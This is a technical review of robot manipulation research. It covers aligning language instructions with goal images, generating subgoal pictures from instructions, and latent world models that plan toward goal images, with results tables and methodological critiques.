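Myers and colleagues write that alignment with the goal image alone "fails almost completely", but their detailed results give it 41% and show a near-total failure only for the version without CLIP. The numbers would fit the text if the labels of those two columns were swapped, but that is a guess. Either way, in a scene where several instructions concern the same few objects, aligning with the change did much better than aligning with the goal image alone, though the exact size of the gap is unclear.

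The version trained without unlabelled trajectories mostly reached for the right objects but handled them badly. So, roughly as intended, the robot learned what to do from the sentences and how to move from the unlabelled recordings. A test without the robot also supports this. Given an instruction and 256 pairs of images from new recordings, the encoders ranked the correct pair in their top five 86% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. The figure was 73% with 3,000 labels and 52% with 1,000. A few thousand labels were therefore enough for most of this accuracy, though it was still rising at 7,000.

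GRIF's developers say it is badly suited to instructions about how to do a task, such as pouring water slowly, because the encoder h receives only the first and last images.

### Visual encoders shaped by language

GRIF learned its alignment from robot recordings. Videos of people are far more plentiful, and many have captions, but they contain no robot actions. R3M, from 2022, uses such videos to train an image encoder for robots. Its training aligns video frames with captions, so language influences which image features the encoder represents. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the finished encoder accepts only images. A policy built on it therefore needs another way to process sentences.

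One baseline in the GRIF experiment used frozen R3M vectors of the goal image in place of h. It failed at all 15 instructions. GRIF's developers attribute this to freezing the encoder, which kept it from adapting to the sentences during joint training. The result provides little evidence about how well R3M represents the current camera image, which is its usual use.

LIV trains an image encoder and a text encoder that share one space. It starts from CLIP and continues training on EPIC-KITCHENS, head-camera recordings of people cooking and cleaning, with 90,000 captioned segments. One part of its loss is InfoNCE between the caption and the last frame. The other part, taken from an earlier method for images alone, trains the similarity between any frame and the last frame to act as a value function, a measure of how far the task has progressed. Because the first part places the last frame near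 the caption, frames should also get closer to the caption as the task proceeds.

In a video of someone opening a drawer, a frame's similarity to the instruction "open the drawer" might be 0.1 while the hand is at rest, 0.3 when it holds the handle and 0.7 when the drawer is open. The increases, 0.2 and 0.4, can serve as rewards for a robot. LIV also used such rewards in planning.

Ma and colleagues also prove that if every video consists of one repeated frame, the language version of their value loss reduces, up to a constant, to InfoNCE, the loss used to train CLIP. They found that fine-tuning CLIP with the LIV loss worked far better for control than fine-tuning it with CLIP's own loss, which uses only the last frame of each video.

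Even so, LIV attaches the caption to a single frame, so the objection about the pan moved to the left still applies, at least in part. The earlier frames affect how the space is arranged, but the image encoder processes one frame at a time and cannot represent a difference between two.

### Tasks with several steps

In GRIF's tests, the robot moved one object per instruction. In *Temporal Representation Alignment*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wanted a policy that could combine steps it had only seen separately. They kept an InfoNCE loss between sentences and goals and added another between each state and a later state from the same trajectory. The added loss resembles the contrastive method of Eysenbach and colleagues, but leaves out the action.

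Suppose one recording shows a robot opening a drawer, and another shows it taking a spoon out of a drawer that is already open. No recording shows both steps. The added loss pulls the representation of the open-drawer state towards those of the goals that follow it, so the goals "drawer open" and "spoon out of the drawer" end up near each other. If the policy is given the spoon goal when the drawer is closed, the goal's representation is close to that of "drawer open", which the policy has learned to act on.

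On 13 real tasks with a WidowX arm, the method averaged 78% success with instructions and 72% with goal images. Without the temporal loss, the averages fell to 20% and 18%. With instructions, its lead over the best alternative was largest on tasks that string together similar steps, such as putting several spoons on towels, where it succeeded 89% of the time against 30%. The lead was smaller on tasks where one step depends on another, such as taking an item out of a closed drawer, at 60% against 33%. On single steps, the method did not differ significantly from the alternatives.

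The paper misleadingly calls the weaker version GRIF. By the paper's equations, both versions align the sentence with the goal image alone, whereas GRIF's developers had argued two years earlier for including the start image too. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the temporal loss, but it doesn't test whether aligning sentences with changes works. It also no longer tests learning from scarce labels, because the training set had about 72,000 annotations for some 50,000 trajectories. The temporal loss doesn't replace reinforcement learning everywhere. On a simulated task with a single cube and no language, it reached 9%, against 99% for a method with a learned value function.

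Contrastive alignment has since become routine. *Long-VLA* (2025), a system for long sequences of tasks, uses frozen CLIP encoders for both image and language goals and adds an InfoNCE loss with a weight of 0.1. Because the encoders are frozen, this loss can only adjust the layers that come after them. On a real task of putting blocks into a bowl one after another, the robot completed an average of 5.5 of 8 steps, compared with 2.3 for the policy *Long-VLA* was built on. But *Long-VLA* also splits each step into a moving phase and an interaction phase and uses different cameras in each. The ablations test those changes but not the alignment loss, so they don't show how much the loss contributed.

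### Aligning movements with words

Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, measured how much a pair of images misses. They took 27,271 recordings from a WidowX dataset and trained classifiers to guess the verb in the instruction, such as "push", "fold" or "sweep". Some classifiers saw the first and last frames, some saw the arm's movements and some saw both. The two frames provided 0.282 bits of information about the verb that the movements lacked, and the movements provided 0.059 bits that the frames lacked. (One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.)

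GRIF therefore has a small blind spot, at least for the 17 verbs in this dataset. It may be larger for the instructions people would like to give a robot. The analysis covers only verbs, and an adverb such as "slowly" has much less to do with the final picture.

Li and colleagues then aligned language with the actions themselves. Many VLAs output movements as codes from a fixed vocabulary. A separate network, the tokenizer, learns this vocabulary beforehand by compressing and reconstructing recorded movements. Li and colleagues' tokenizer represents eight time steps of arm movement with seven codes, each with 256 options. Codes that reconstruct movements with little error can still lose distinctions that matter for language, since a slight rotation of the wrist may be all that separates turning an object from pushing it.

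The SALT tokenizer has an additional training task, in which a frozen vision-language model receives the codes for a whole recording, as vectors, and has to produce the instruction. Training adjusts the tokenizer to reduce the model's errors. One of the resulting codes appeared almost only in recordings labelled with "flip". Another was used for instructions containing "turn" and also for "lever vertical to front", which describes the same movement without that word.

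| Tokenizer | Success in four simulated tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| FAST, a standard tokenizer based on frequencies | 31.2 |
| SALT without the language task | 42.7 |
| SALT | 71.9 |

The last two rows differ only in the language task, so comparing them isolates its effect, although the results come from 96 simulated attempts per tokenizer with a small VLA. The cause of the gain is less clear, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. All four tasks involve putting or stacking something, and none specifies how the robot should move. SALT evidently made the actions easier for the VLA to predict from an instruction, but we don't yet know whether it helps with instructions about manner, such as pouring slowly.

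### Detail that no sentence mentions

All these methods learn the meaning of words from written sentences, which leave out most of the picture. Lynch and Sermanet told their annotators to describe only the main actions, such as "open the drawer", and not how many centimetres the hand moves before it grasps the handle. This is the right choice for a robot that people will talk to, because people talk that way, but it limits what alignment can preserve.

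Suppose two recordings end with the cup on the plate, one with the handle to the left and one with the handle to the right. Both are labelled "put the cup on the plate", so the contrastive loss pulls their vectors towards the sentence's vector. If both reached a similarity of 1 to the sentence, the two vectors would be identical and the direction of the handle would be lost. But in the worked example, the loss was already close to zero at a similarity of 0.8, and two vectors that each have that similarity to the sentence can be up to 74 degrees apart. The vectors can therefore still record the handle's direction, although the loss has no term for preserving it.

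GRIF's developers consider some of this loss desirable. A policy trained mainly on pictures may come to rely on features that only pictures contain, and it will then do badly when given a sentence. Aligning the encoders first reduces that risk, but the encoded goal photograph may then specify the task less exactly. Lynch and Sermanet's joint training leaves the image encoder freer to keep visual detail, but in the GRIF experiment the resulting policy was much worse at following new instructions.

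The unlabelled recordings can't make up for instructions missing from the labelled data. If no labelled sentence mentions handles, nothing in the robot data connects "with the handle to the left" to the unlabelled recordings, even if they include hundreds of cups placed that way. CLIP was probably trained on captions about handles, which may help a little. Otherwise, the policy may be able to reproduce the result from a photograph, but the user can't request it in words.

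The published tests would hardly reveal any of this. In GRIF's tests, an object counted as being on a towel or in a pot if any part of it was, and as moved to the left if the shift was noticeable. These criteria are about as coarse as the instructions. A more sensitive test would train the policy's encoder once with the alignment loss and once without it, give each version a goal photograph, and measure how closely the cup's final position and angle match the photograph.

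## Instructions turned into goal pictures, 2023 to 2026

A policy that accepts only goal images can follow a language instruction if another model first turns the instruction into a picture. Given the current camera image and "put the cup on the plate", an image generator produces the same view with the cup on the plate, and the policy acts to match it. Pictures and sentences don't need a shared representation space because the policy never receives the sentence. The generator has to ground the instruction instead, by finding the right cup and the right plate. The main reason to use generators trained on captioned web images is that those images cover far more objects than any robot dataset.

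### Editing the camera image

Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*, treated a task as a request to edit a photograph of the workspace. Their system, SuSIE, starts from InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images according to written requests. It is a diffusion model, which means that it begins with random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until an image remains. They trained and ran the system as follows:

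1. Take a recording with an instruction, pick one frame as the current image, and fine-tune the editor to produce the frame about 12 steps later.
2. Separately, train a goal-conditioned policy by behavioural cloning, with later frames up to 20 steps away as goals. This policy receives no instructions.
3. At run time, give the editor the camera image o_t and the instruction ℓ, and sample a subgoal image ĝ from p(g | o_t, ℓ).
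4. Let the policy π(a | o_t, ĝ) pursue the subgoal for 20 steps, then draw a new one from the latest camera image.

The editor and the policy can each learn from data that the other can't use. The editor needs instructions but not robot actions, so it learned from about 75,000 short clips of people handling objects as well as 45,000 labelled robot trajectories. The policy learns from robot actions without instructions, so it could also use another 15,000 unlabelled trajectories.

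A generated subgoal also avoids some of the problems with a user's photograph. The editor starts from the current camera image, so the light, the viewpoint and the spoon on the table should match the scene. The picture shows the arm in mid-task, like the relabelled frames used to train the policy.

Black and colleagues tested SuSIE on a real WidowX arm in three scenes. They compared it with other methods, including a policy of the same design that received the instruction directly and RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter VLA whose training data included over 1.1 million robot trajectories.

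| Scene (success, %) | Instruction given to the policy | RT-2-X | SuSIE | True image of the finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting and objects | 63 | 43 | 87 | 83 |
| New background, slippery bell pepper | 20 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| New table, several new objects | 18 | 75 | 88 | 78 |

In the third scene, the policy that received the instruction often reached for the wrong object. RT-2-X usually attempted the right task but handled objects less precisely, and it never succeeded with the bell pepper, which is almost as wide as the gripper. In CALVIN, SuSIE was trained in three simulated environments and tested in a fourth, where it completed an average of 2.7 of five instructions in a row, compared with 1.3 for the policy given the instruction directly.

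The last column of the table shows that a policy given a real photograph of the finished task did worse than one following generated pictures (66% against 95% in CALVIN), even though the photograph left it nothing to interpret. But the generated pictures also showed a nearer moment. A photograph of the pepper in the pot doesn't show how to pick it up, while a subgoal 12 steps ahead can show the gripper closing around it. The experiment is good evidence for nearby subgoals, but it doesn't show that a generated picture is better than a real one of the same moment.

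### Drawing the whole video

Earlier in 2023, *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues) introduced UniPi, a system that generates a video of the entire task. UniPi takes the first camera image and the instruction, generates a few widely spaced frames, and then fills in the frames between them. An inverse dynamics model, a small network that estimates which action leads from one frame to the next, turns the video into robot commands.

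In a simulated task with coloured blocks, UniPi followed 60.1% of new instructions to put a block somewhere and 46.1% of those to place it relative to another block. The best alternatives reached 13.2% and 9.6%. Much of UniPi's success depended on training its video generator with the first frame as an input. Without that input, the video could drift away from the real scene, and success on familiar instructions to put a block somewhere was 13.2%, compared with at least 52.4% with it.

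For real scenes, Du and colleagues evaluated the videos without running a robot. They used a classifier to check whether the task looked complete in the last frame. It classified 77.1% of the videos as complete when the generator had been pretrained on web data, and 72.6% when it had not. These figures don't measure whether a robot could carry out the plan.

A video could convey what a single goal image can't, such as a slow pour, but many more frames have to be accurate. If the cup jumps 3 centimetres between two frames, the inverse dynamics model has to find an action for a movement that no arm could make. SuSIE's policy, by contrast, only has to reach the next subgoal and can choose its own movements to get there. When Black and colleagues rebuilt UniPi for their real-robot comparison, it succeeded in 0 to 5% of trials per scene, which they attribute to inconsistent frames. Their version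 lacked the original's private pretrained models and worked at low resolution, so the result reflects the video models available to them in 2023 more than the idea of planning with video.

### Drawing the subgoal inside the policy

SuSIE and UniPi both use separate networks for the picture and the actions. *CoT-VLA* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single VLA for both, with seven billion parameters, built on a model that can generate images as well as take them as input. It first generates a subgoal image, token by token, and then ten actions to reach it. The name refers to chain of thought, in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer.

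On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, CoT-VLA averaged 81.1% success, compared with 76.5% for a fine-tuned OpenVLA. Most of the difference came from long tasks, where CoT-VLA scored 69.0% and OpenVLA 53.7%. When two tasks began with similar scenes, some policies that did not generate a subgoal image ignored the instruction and did the wrong task. Generating the image made this less common. On a real WidowX arm, CoT-VLA was barely ahead, averaging 61% to OpenVLA's 59% over four tasks with ten trials each. SuSIE averaged 25%, although its pictures looked better than CoT-VLA's.

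Zhao and colleagues also ran the comparison that SuSIE's experiment lacked. For two unfamiliar tasks, they recorded a demonstration and gave the policy goal images from it instead of generated ones. With generated images, the robot succeeded in one of five attempts at the first task and none at the second, compared with three and two with the recorded images. The sample is very small, but the results suggest that bad images caused many of the failures and that about half would remain even with good images.

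### Subgoal pictures in π0.7

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about five billion parameters that can use subgoal images or work without them. Its prompt can also include the overall task, the current subtask, and notes on the desired speed and quality. Physical Intelligence released the model in April 2026.

If the task is "clean the kitchen", a separate language policy or a person supplies the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door". This instruction does not specify how the gripper should hold the handle, so a picture generator draws the scene as it should look at the end of the subtask. It draws up to three views, one from the front camera and one from each wrist camera. The front view best shows where objects should end up, and the wrist views best show what the gripper should be doing.

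The generator began as BAGEL, an image model with 14 billion parameters that can interpret, edit and create images. Ai and colleagues trained it further on robot recordings and first-person videos of people, cut into segments, each with a description. They also mixed in ordinary image-editing and video data to preserve its general knowledge. The accuracy of the cuts strongly affected the pictures, which makes sense because the generator learns to draw the last frame of each segment. If a segment ends too late, that frame may show the robot already doing something else.

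At run time, the system requests new pictures when the subtask changes or when 4 seconds have passed since the last ones. The robot keeps moving in the meantime and switches to the new pictures when they are ready.

Only 25% of the training examples include subgoal images. Given a picture of the near future, the network chooses an action mostly by working out how to get from the current frame to that one, which it learns to do quickly. If every example had a subgoal image, the policy would presumably learn little from the words. The subtask text is missing from 30% of the examples with images, or 7.5% of all examples. This trains the model to work with either input alone, and avoids the failure that Fang and colleagues saw when they removed the sentence from a policy that had always been given one.

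Some of the training pictures are real frames from later in the same recording. A quarter of these show the end of the segment, and the rest show a random moment within the next 4 seconds, so the policy learns to pursue both near and more distant subgoals. In other training examples, a generated picture replaces the real future frame. Generated pictures may contain errors, such as a bent handle or a finger in the wrong place, and a policy trained only on recorded frames would first encounter these errors when controlling the robot.

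The effect of adding subgoal pictures at run time depended on the task:

| Test | With subgoal pictures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, such as "put the spoon to the left of the fork" | Little to gain, since older models without pictures also succeeded |
| Unusual ones, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" | Better |
| Moving food from the microwave to the fridge, when the training data only shows the opposite | Success depended on them |
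| Folding laundry with a type of arm that had no folding data | Better |
| Using an air fryer or toaster for the first time, with a person giving each step | Better |
| Short new tasks, such as spinning a desk fan | About the same |

When given subgoal pictures, the robot folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and had never folded a shirt with them, succeeded 80.6% of the time in 30 trials.

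The pictures helped most where the sentence was hard to interpret, contradicted common patterns in the data, or had to be carried out with an unfamiliar robot body. This fits Ai and colleagues' view that the generator contributes knowledge from the web. But generating the pictures also added a 14-billion-parameter model to a five-billion-parameter system, so the comparison doesn't show whether the policy needed a picture or just a better interpretation of the sentence. One could test this by having the larger model rewrite "the fruit on the largest plate" as "the pear on the blue plate" and giving the policy only the new words.

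### Adding a picture to a finished policy

Fang and colleagues wanted the same benefit without retraining a large model. Their method, GIFT, generates one picture of the finished task from the first camera image and uses it until the task ends. The prompt describes two images side by side, with the robot's current view on the left and the same view after the task on the right. The image editor then fills in the right half.

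The policy then has to use a picture it was never trained to expect. If F_o is the encoded camera image and F_g the encoded goal picture, GIFT computes

E = Z(P_g(F_g − F_o)) + P_o(F_o)

where P_g and P_o are layers that convert the features to the policy's format. Z is an added layer whose weights all start at zero, so at first E is just P_o(F_o) and the policy behaves exactly as before. Training then raises the influence of the picture gradually. As a toy example, let each feature be a single number and ignore P_g and P_o. If F_o is 3 and F_g is 5, the difference is 2. With a weight of 0 in Z the result is 3, and with a weight of 0.5 it is 4. Once the scene matches the picture, the difference is zero and the picture has no more effect. Using the difference in place of the goal features alone raised average success in one test from 57.5% to 67.7%, which is reminiscent of GRIF's finding that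 a sentence is easier to match with a change than with an end state.

| Policy and test (success, %) | Original | With GIFT |
|---|---|---|
| CogACT, simulated Google robot | 74.5 | 80.5 |
| Same, with varied lighting, backgrounds and textures | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| CogACT, simulated WidowX | 51.3 | 67.7 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 76.5 | 81.2 |
| π0.5, real arm, picking up an object | 56.7 | 71.7 |
| Same, in dim light | 33.3 | 51.7 |

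The gains are larger in altered conditions, at least for CogACT. The real-robot figures need some caution. The version with pictures had one more round of training than the version without, and 71.7% and 51.7% are impossible scores for the reported 30 trials if each trial simply succeeds or fails. A better reason to credit the pictures is a test in which Fang and colleagues kept the trained policy fixed and changed only the picture. These are averages over the four parts of LIBERO:

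| Goal picture | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None, original OpenVLA | 76.5 |
| Deliberately degraded picture | 47.0 |
| Picture from SuSIE's editor | 47.0 |
| Picture from a faster editor | 77.8 |
| Picture from GIFT's own editor | 81.2 |
| True image of the finished task | 81.7 |

### Wrong pictures and unreachable ones

A bad picture was far worse than no picture. The policy had the instruction in every row of that table but still lost almost 30 points with the degraded pictures, so the instruction evidently did little to correct them.

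GIFT's pictures were nearly as useful as the true images, but its editor had been trained on part of LIBERO, while SuSIE's was used as released. In simulated stacking, the results were 41.1% with generated pictures and 52.5% with true ones. In the small CoT-VLA experiment with unfamiliar tasks, the gap between the two was 40 points. Generated pictures therefore seem least reliable on new tasks, the tasks where knowledge from the web is supposed to help.

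SuSIE's editor sometimes invented objects in the background, particularly if it had trained without the videos of people, but the policy mostly ignored them. Black and colleagues infer that the policy attends mainly to the gripper and the target object. A picture with the wrong object in the gripper would be much more harmful, however realistic it looked. This agrees with Chatterjee and colleagues, who found that showing the right object in the right final state predicts success, while photorealism doesn't.

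The generator also has to draw things the camera can't see. For "take the spoon out of the drawer", it must invent a spoon, and the real one may be larger or at the back of the drawer. Du and colleagues list such inventions as a risk whenever part of the scene is hidden.

Other pictures are correct but beyond the robot's abilities. SuSIE's editor and policy are trained separately, so the editor can draw anything like what the recordings show, even if the policy can't reach it. It may draw the gripper holding the cup by its handle, a grasp the policy usually fumbles, when holding it by the rim would have worked. Black and colleagues partly allowed for this by training the policy on goals slightly further away than the editor's usual subgoals. They still found that the policy often limited the system's performance, and suggest making the editor account for what the policy can do.

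A program can also reject pictures before the robot acts on them. GHIL-Glue, a 2024 successor to SuSIE, filters out subgoals that are inconsistent with the scene or don't advance the task. In a comparison by Fang and colleagues, GHIL-Glue averaged 40.3% on four simulated WidowX tasks, while SuSIE averaged 31.9%. GHIL-Glue also changes how the policy is trained, so the filter may account for only part of the gain.

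### Waiting for the picture

UniPi could take a minute to generate a highly realistic video, though early experiments with a faster sampler cut the time by a factor of 16. CoT-VLA generates 256 image tokens before each set of actions, which makes it about seven times slower on average than generating actions directly.

GIFT takes 4.2 seconds to draw its picture, which it does once per task. This lengthened whole attempts by 23% to 64%, depending on the policy, even though the robots needed slightly fewer steps. An editor that took 1.1 seconds was less accurate in all nine groups of tasks that Fang and colleagues tested. Because GIFT draws the picture only once, it can also go out of date. If someone moves the plate after the first second, the goal picture still shows it in the old place.

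π0.7 replaces its pictures often enough to notice such a change, but this takes a lot of hardware. Generating a set takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 graphics cards, in addition to the card that runs the policy. Most of the robots receive 50 commands a second, so about 60 commands go out before a new set arrives, all of them based on the previous one.

### Choices the user never sees

If there are two plates on the table, "Put the cup on the plate" doesn't specify which one. A person might ask, but an image generator has to draw the cup on one of them. The policy receives that image as its goal, and nothing in the image shows that the user didn't choose the plate. The image also fixes the direction of the handle and the cup's exact position, so the policy pursues only one of the many outcomes the instruction allowed.

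Systems that draw new subgoals along the way could switch plates partway through. If the generator picked each plate with equal probability every time, three pictures would all show the same plate only a quarter of the time. In practice, the arm will already be closer to one plate in the second picture, which should make the generator more likely to pick that plate but doesn't guarantee it.

Fang and colleagues repeated GIFT's picture generation with three random seeds, and average success on three types of task varied by less than two percentage points. This is reassuring about the quality of the pictures, but it doesn't measure whether the seeds led to different outcomes for the same sentence. The tasks also had clear targets, which left less room for such differences.

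Showing the picture to the user before the robot moves might catch some of these errors. Du and colleagues argue that people can easily check a plan shown as a video, but neither they nor the experiments with SuSIE, CoT-VLA, π0.7 or GIFT tested this with users. A person would probably notice the wrong plate at once, but would be less likely to notice that the cup had shifted by 2 centimetres. Most people couldn't tell whether the robot could manage a particular grasp.

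The number of pictures also affects whether a user can approve them. GIFT generates one per task, which a user could reasonably approve, though a picture of the finished scene doesn't show what the arm will do on the way. π0.7 generates a new set at least every 4 seconds, so a user would have to approve at least 75 sets during a five-minute task. One workable compromise might be to show the user the final picture only when several samples differ on something important, such as which plate to use.

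### Whether the robot needs the picture at all

Several later papers question the step of drawing a goal image. *ACoT-VLA* (2026) argues that goal images are too indirect a guide for precise movement and has the model generate a rough sequence of actions first. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) describes the reported gains from intermediate reasoning in VLAs as limited and inconsistent. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) keeps the intermediate visual steps as latents, so the model doesn't have to draw them.

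Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GenPA*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter image generator to output actions, without training it to predict future images. During training, the model also learned to generate a depth map of the current scene, which shows how far away each surface is. At run time it generates no images and takes 20.9 milliseconds to produce each set of actions on one H100 GPU.

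GenPA succeeded in 99.1% of trials on LIBERO, though Deng and colleagues used the same benchmark to select the checkpoint. On a harder version with altered cameras, lighting and wording, it reached 83.8%, slightly below π0.5's 85.9%. A policy can therefore use much of what an image generator has learned without needing a goal picture. The tests don't include the unusual instructions for which π0.7's pictures were most useful, so they don't show whether generating a picture still helps with those. GenPA also gives the user no picture to check.

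## Latent world models that plan towards a goal image, 2024 to 2026

A goal image can guide either a policy or a planner. Starting in 2024, researchers building planners guided by goal images moved from predicting video to predicting latents, an approach that had previously given mixed results.

### From pixels to patches

The latents that did poorly in Nair and Finn's maze came from an autoencoder. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead used DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a large and varied collection of images. They objected to the older designs because generating an image for every candidate future takes a lot of computation, and because latents trained for reconstruction may lack the information that a task needs.

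DINOv2 is an image encoder that divides an image into small squares, called patches, and produces a vector for each. Zhou and colleagues kept it frozen and trained a transformer to predict all the patch vectors of the next frame from recent frames and actions. To plan, the cross-entropy method (CEM) searches for actions that reduce the squared distance between the predicted patch vectors and those of the goal image. A separate decoder can turn predictions back into pictures for people to inspect, but the planner doesn't use it. Planning got worse when the predictor was also trained to reconstruct images.

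They tested six simulated environments, including Push-T, where the robot has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. These are the results for three of them:

| World model (success, %) | Passing through a door in a wall | Reaching with an arm | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one vector per patch | 96 | 92 | 90 |
| DINOv2, one vector per image | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| R3M, one vector per image | 34 | 40 | 42 |
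| DreamerV3, which learns latents by reconstructing images | 100 | 64 | 30 |

The first two rows use the same encoder, so the difference between them comes from keeping a separate vector for each place in the image. A single vector evidently loses some of the spatial detail that pushing requires. The comparison with DreamerV3 is less fair, because it was designed to learn from rewards and Zhou and colleagues trained it without any. Their own model's success rate fell to 34% when the block had a shape that was not in the training data.

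### How V-JEPA 2-AC learns and plans

V-JEPA 2-AC applies much the same design to real robot arms. Assran and colleagues first trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder, which has about a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and trained the model to predict the latents of those parts from the rest. This stage used no robot actions.

They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of video from DROID, a public dataset of people remotely controlling a Franka arm. The recordings had no task labels and included both failures and successes. Each training clip lasted 4 seconds and had 16 frames. For each frame k, the predictor received the image latent z_k, the gripper state s_k (position, orientation and opening) and the action a_k.

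The training loss has two parts. The first, called teacher forcing, tests one-step predictions that start from real frames:

loss₁ = (1/15) Σ ‖ẑ_{k+1} − z_{k+1}‖₁, summed over k = 1 to 15

Here ẑ_{k+1} is the predicted latent and z_{k+1} is the encoder's latent for the real frame. A planner that looks several steps ahead has to feed the model its own predictions, which contain small errors. The second part, the rollout loss, prepares the model for this by having it predict two steps in a row without seeing the frame in between:

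loss₂ = ‖P(a_1, a_2; s_1, z_1) − z_3‖₁

P stands for running the predictor on a sequence of actions. Training minimises the sum of the two losses and updates only the predictor's weights.

The planning cost is the L1 distance given earlier, ‖P(a_1, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁, where z_goal is the latent of the goal photograph. In each of ten rounds, CEM samples 800 candidates and keeps the best 10, for a total of 8,000 predicted futures. Each action can move the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres. In the reported experiments T was 1, so the planner only compared the results of single actions. The model could plan further ahead, but this took more time, and Assran and colleagues found single actions sufficient for their tasks.

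### Trials in two labs

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two labs that don't appear in DROID, using one ordinary camera and no training data from either lab. They compared it with Octo, the open policy that accepts goal images, after fine-tuning Octo on the whole DROID dataset with hindsight relabelling. Each lab ran ten trials per task, so every figure here represents 20 trials:

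| Task (success, %) | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

The difference on cup pick-and-place, 16 successes against 3, is too large to be chance. The absolute figures are less certain, because success rates for both objects were higher on pick-and-place than on grasping alone, even though pick-and-place includes a grasp. Object positions and starting poses varied between trials, so the tasks may have differed in difficulty in other ways.

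A second comparison, in one lab, tested whether planning with latents works better than planning with generated video. The researchers fine-tuned Cosmos, a video generator with seven billion parameters, to respond to robot actions, then planned with it in a similar way.

| | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per round | 800 | 80 |
| Time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 80% |
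| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 0% |

Predicting in latent space was much faster: on the same graphics card, each predicted future took about 0.002 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 0.3 seconds with Cosmos. The success rates don't show whether the latent predictions were also better, because the search with Cosmos used only a tenth as many candidates. With the same number, Cosmos would have needed about 40 minutes for each action.

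Even 16 seconds per action is slow. A pick-and-place attempt has 18 actions, so the robot spends almost five minutes planning.

### The arm outweighs the cup

The pick-and-place results depended on two subgoal images, which the robot received along with the photograph of the finished scene. One showed the gripper holding the object, and the other showed the object near its destination.

Suppose the arm covers 30 patches of the image and the cup covers 4. The goal photograph shows the cup on the plate and the arm just above it. Each wrong patch adds 1 to the cost, and a misplaced object counts twice, as in the earlier example with pixels. (In the real encoder, each patch's vector also depends on the rest of the image, so real costs are less tidy.)

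| Imagined future | Error from the arm | Error from the cup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has moved | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Arm as in the photograph, cup left behind | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Gripper around the cup, which hasn't moved yet | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Cup on the plate, arm somewhere else | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Cup on the plate, arm as in the photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Matching the arm's pose lowers the cost by 60, while placing the cup lowers it by 8. The full solution has the lowest cost, and a planner that looked far enough ahead could find it. A planner that looks only one action ahead sends the empty gripper towards the plate, because moving to the cup doesn't lower the cost. Once the arm is above the plate, fetching the cup would raise the cost from 8 to 68 before lowering it to 0, so the robot stays where it is. Comparing latents therefore has the same weakness as pixel error, because adding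 up the differences over all patches favours whatever covers the most patches.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC failed every pick-and-place attempt on a real robot arm when it received only the final goal image.

The arm's large share of the cost becomes helpful when the planner is given subgoal images. If the first image shows the gripper around the cup, matching the arm's pose brings the gripper to the cup. The second image shows the cup in the gripper near the plate, so carrying the cup there lowers the cost from 68 to 0. The third image shows the finished scene.

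The planner switches images on a fixed schedule, with 4 actions for the first, 10 for the second and 4 for the third. If the gripper misses the cup in the first four actions, the planner still switches to the second image, and an empty gripper can then match most of that image. To produce the subgoal images, someone also has to decide how to divide up the task and stage a scene in which the robot already holds the cup, which is much more work than photographing a finished arrangement.

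### Where the camera stands

V-JEPA 2-AC has no information about the camera's position, so it has to infer from the image which way "left" or "forward" is for the robot. This is sometimes impossible, because the robot's base is often out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one for all their experiments.

They later measured the problem by moving the camera around the table, making the arm perform 200 random movements at each camera position, and using the planner to infer the action behind each movement. The inferred actions were off by about 1.6 centimetres on average, for movements of about 5 centimetres. Most of the error was a rotation that grew steadily as the camera moved. In the reaching tests, the arm still came within 4 centimetres of its target because the planner kept replanning from new camera images, but its route was less direct.

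The robot could easily correct a rotation by making some random movements, comparing them with the movements the planner infers, and rotating all later actions accordingly. The researchers suggest this but didn't use it in their trials. Learning from video has therefore not entirely removed the need for calibration, which classical visual servoing also has.

### Which design choices matter

In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025), Terver, Yang and colleagues varied the components of DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC one at a time. The best choices depended on the data:

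| Component | Simulated navigation | Real manipulation data |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Small DINOv2 | Large DINOv3 |
| Layers in the predictor | 6 | 12 |
| Steps predicted in a row during training | 2 | 6 |
| Frames of context | 3 | 5 |
| Cost | Squared distance | Squared distance |
| Search | CEM | CEM |

DINO encoders did better than V-JEPA encoders of the same size. Terver and colleagues think this is because DINO separates objects more sharply, so a moving cup changes only a few patches and the predictor can learn its motion more easily. Larger models helped only with real robot data. Adding the gripper's measured position as an input also helped. In one simulated task, arms without this input got near the goal and then oscillated, since a small remaining distance hardly changes the latent.

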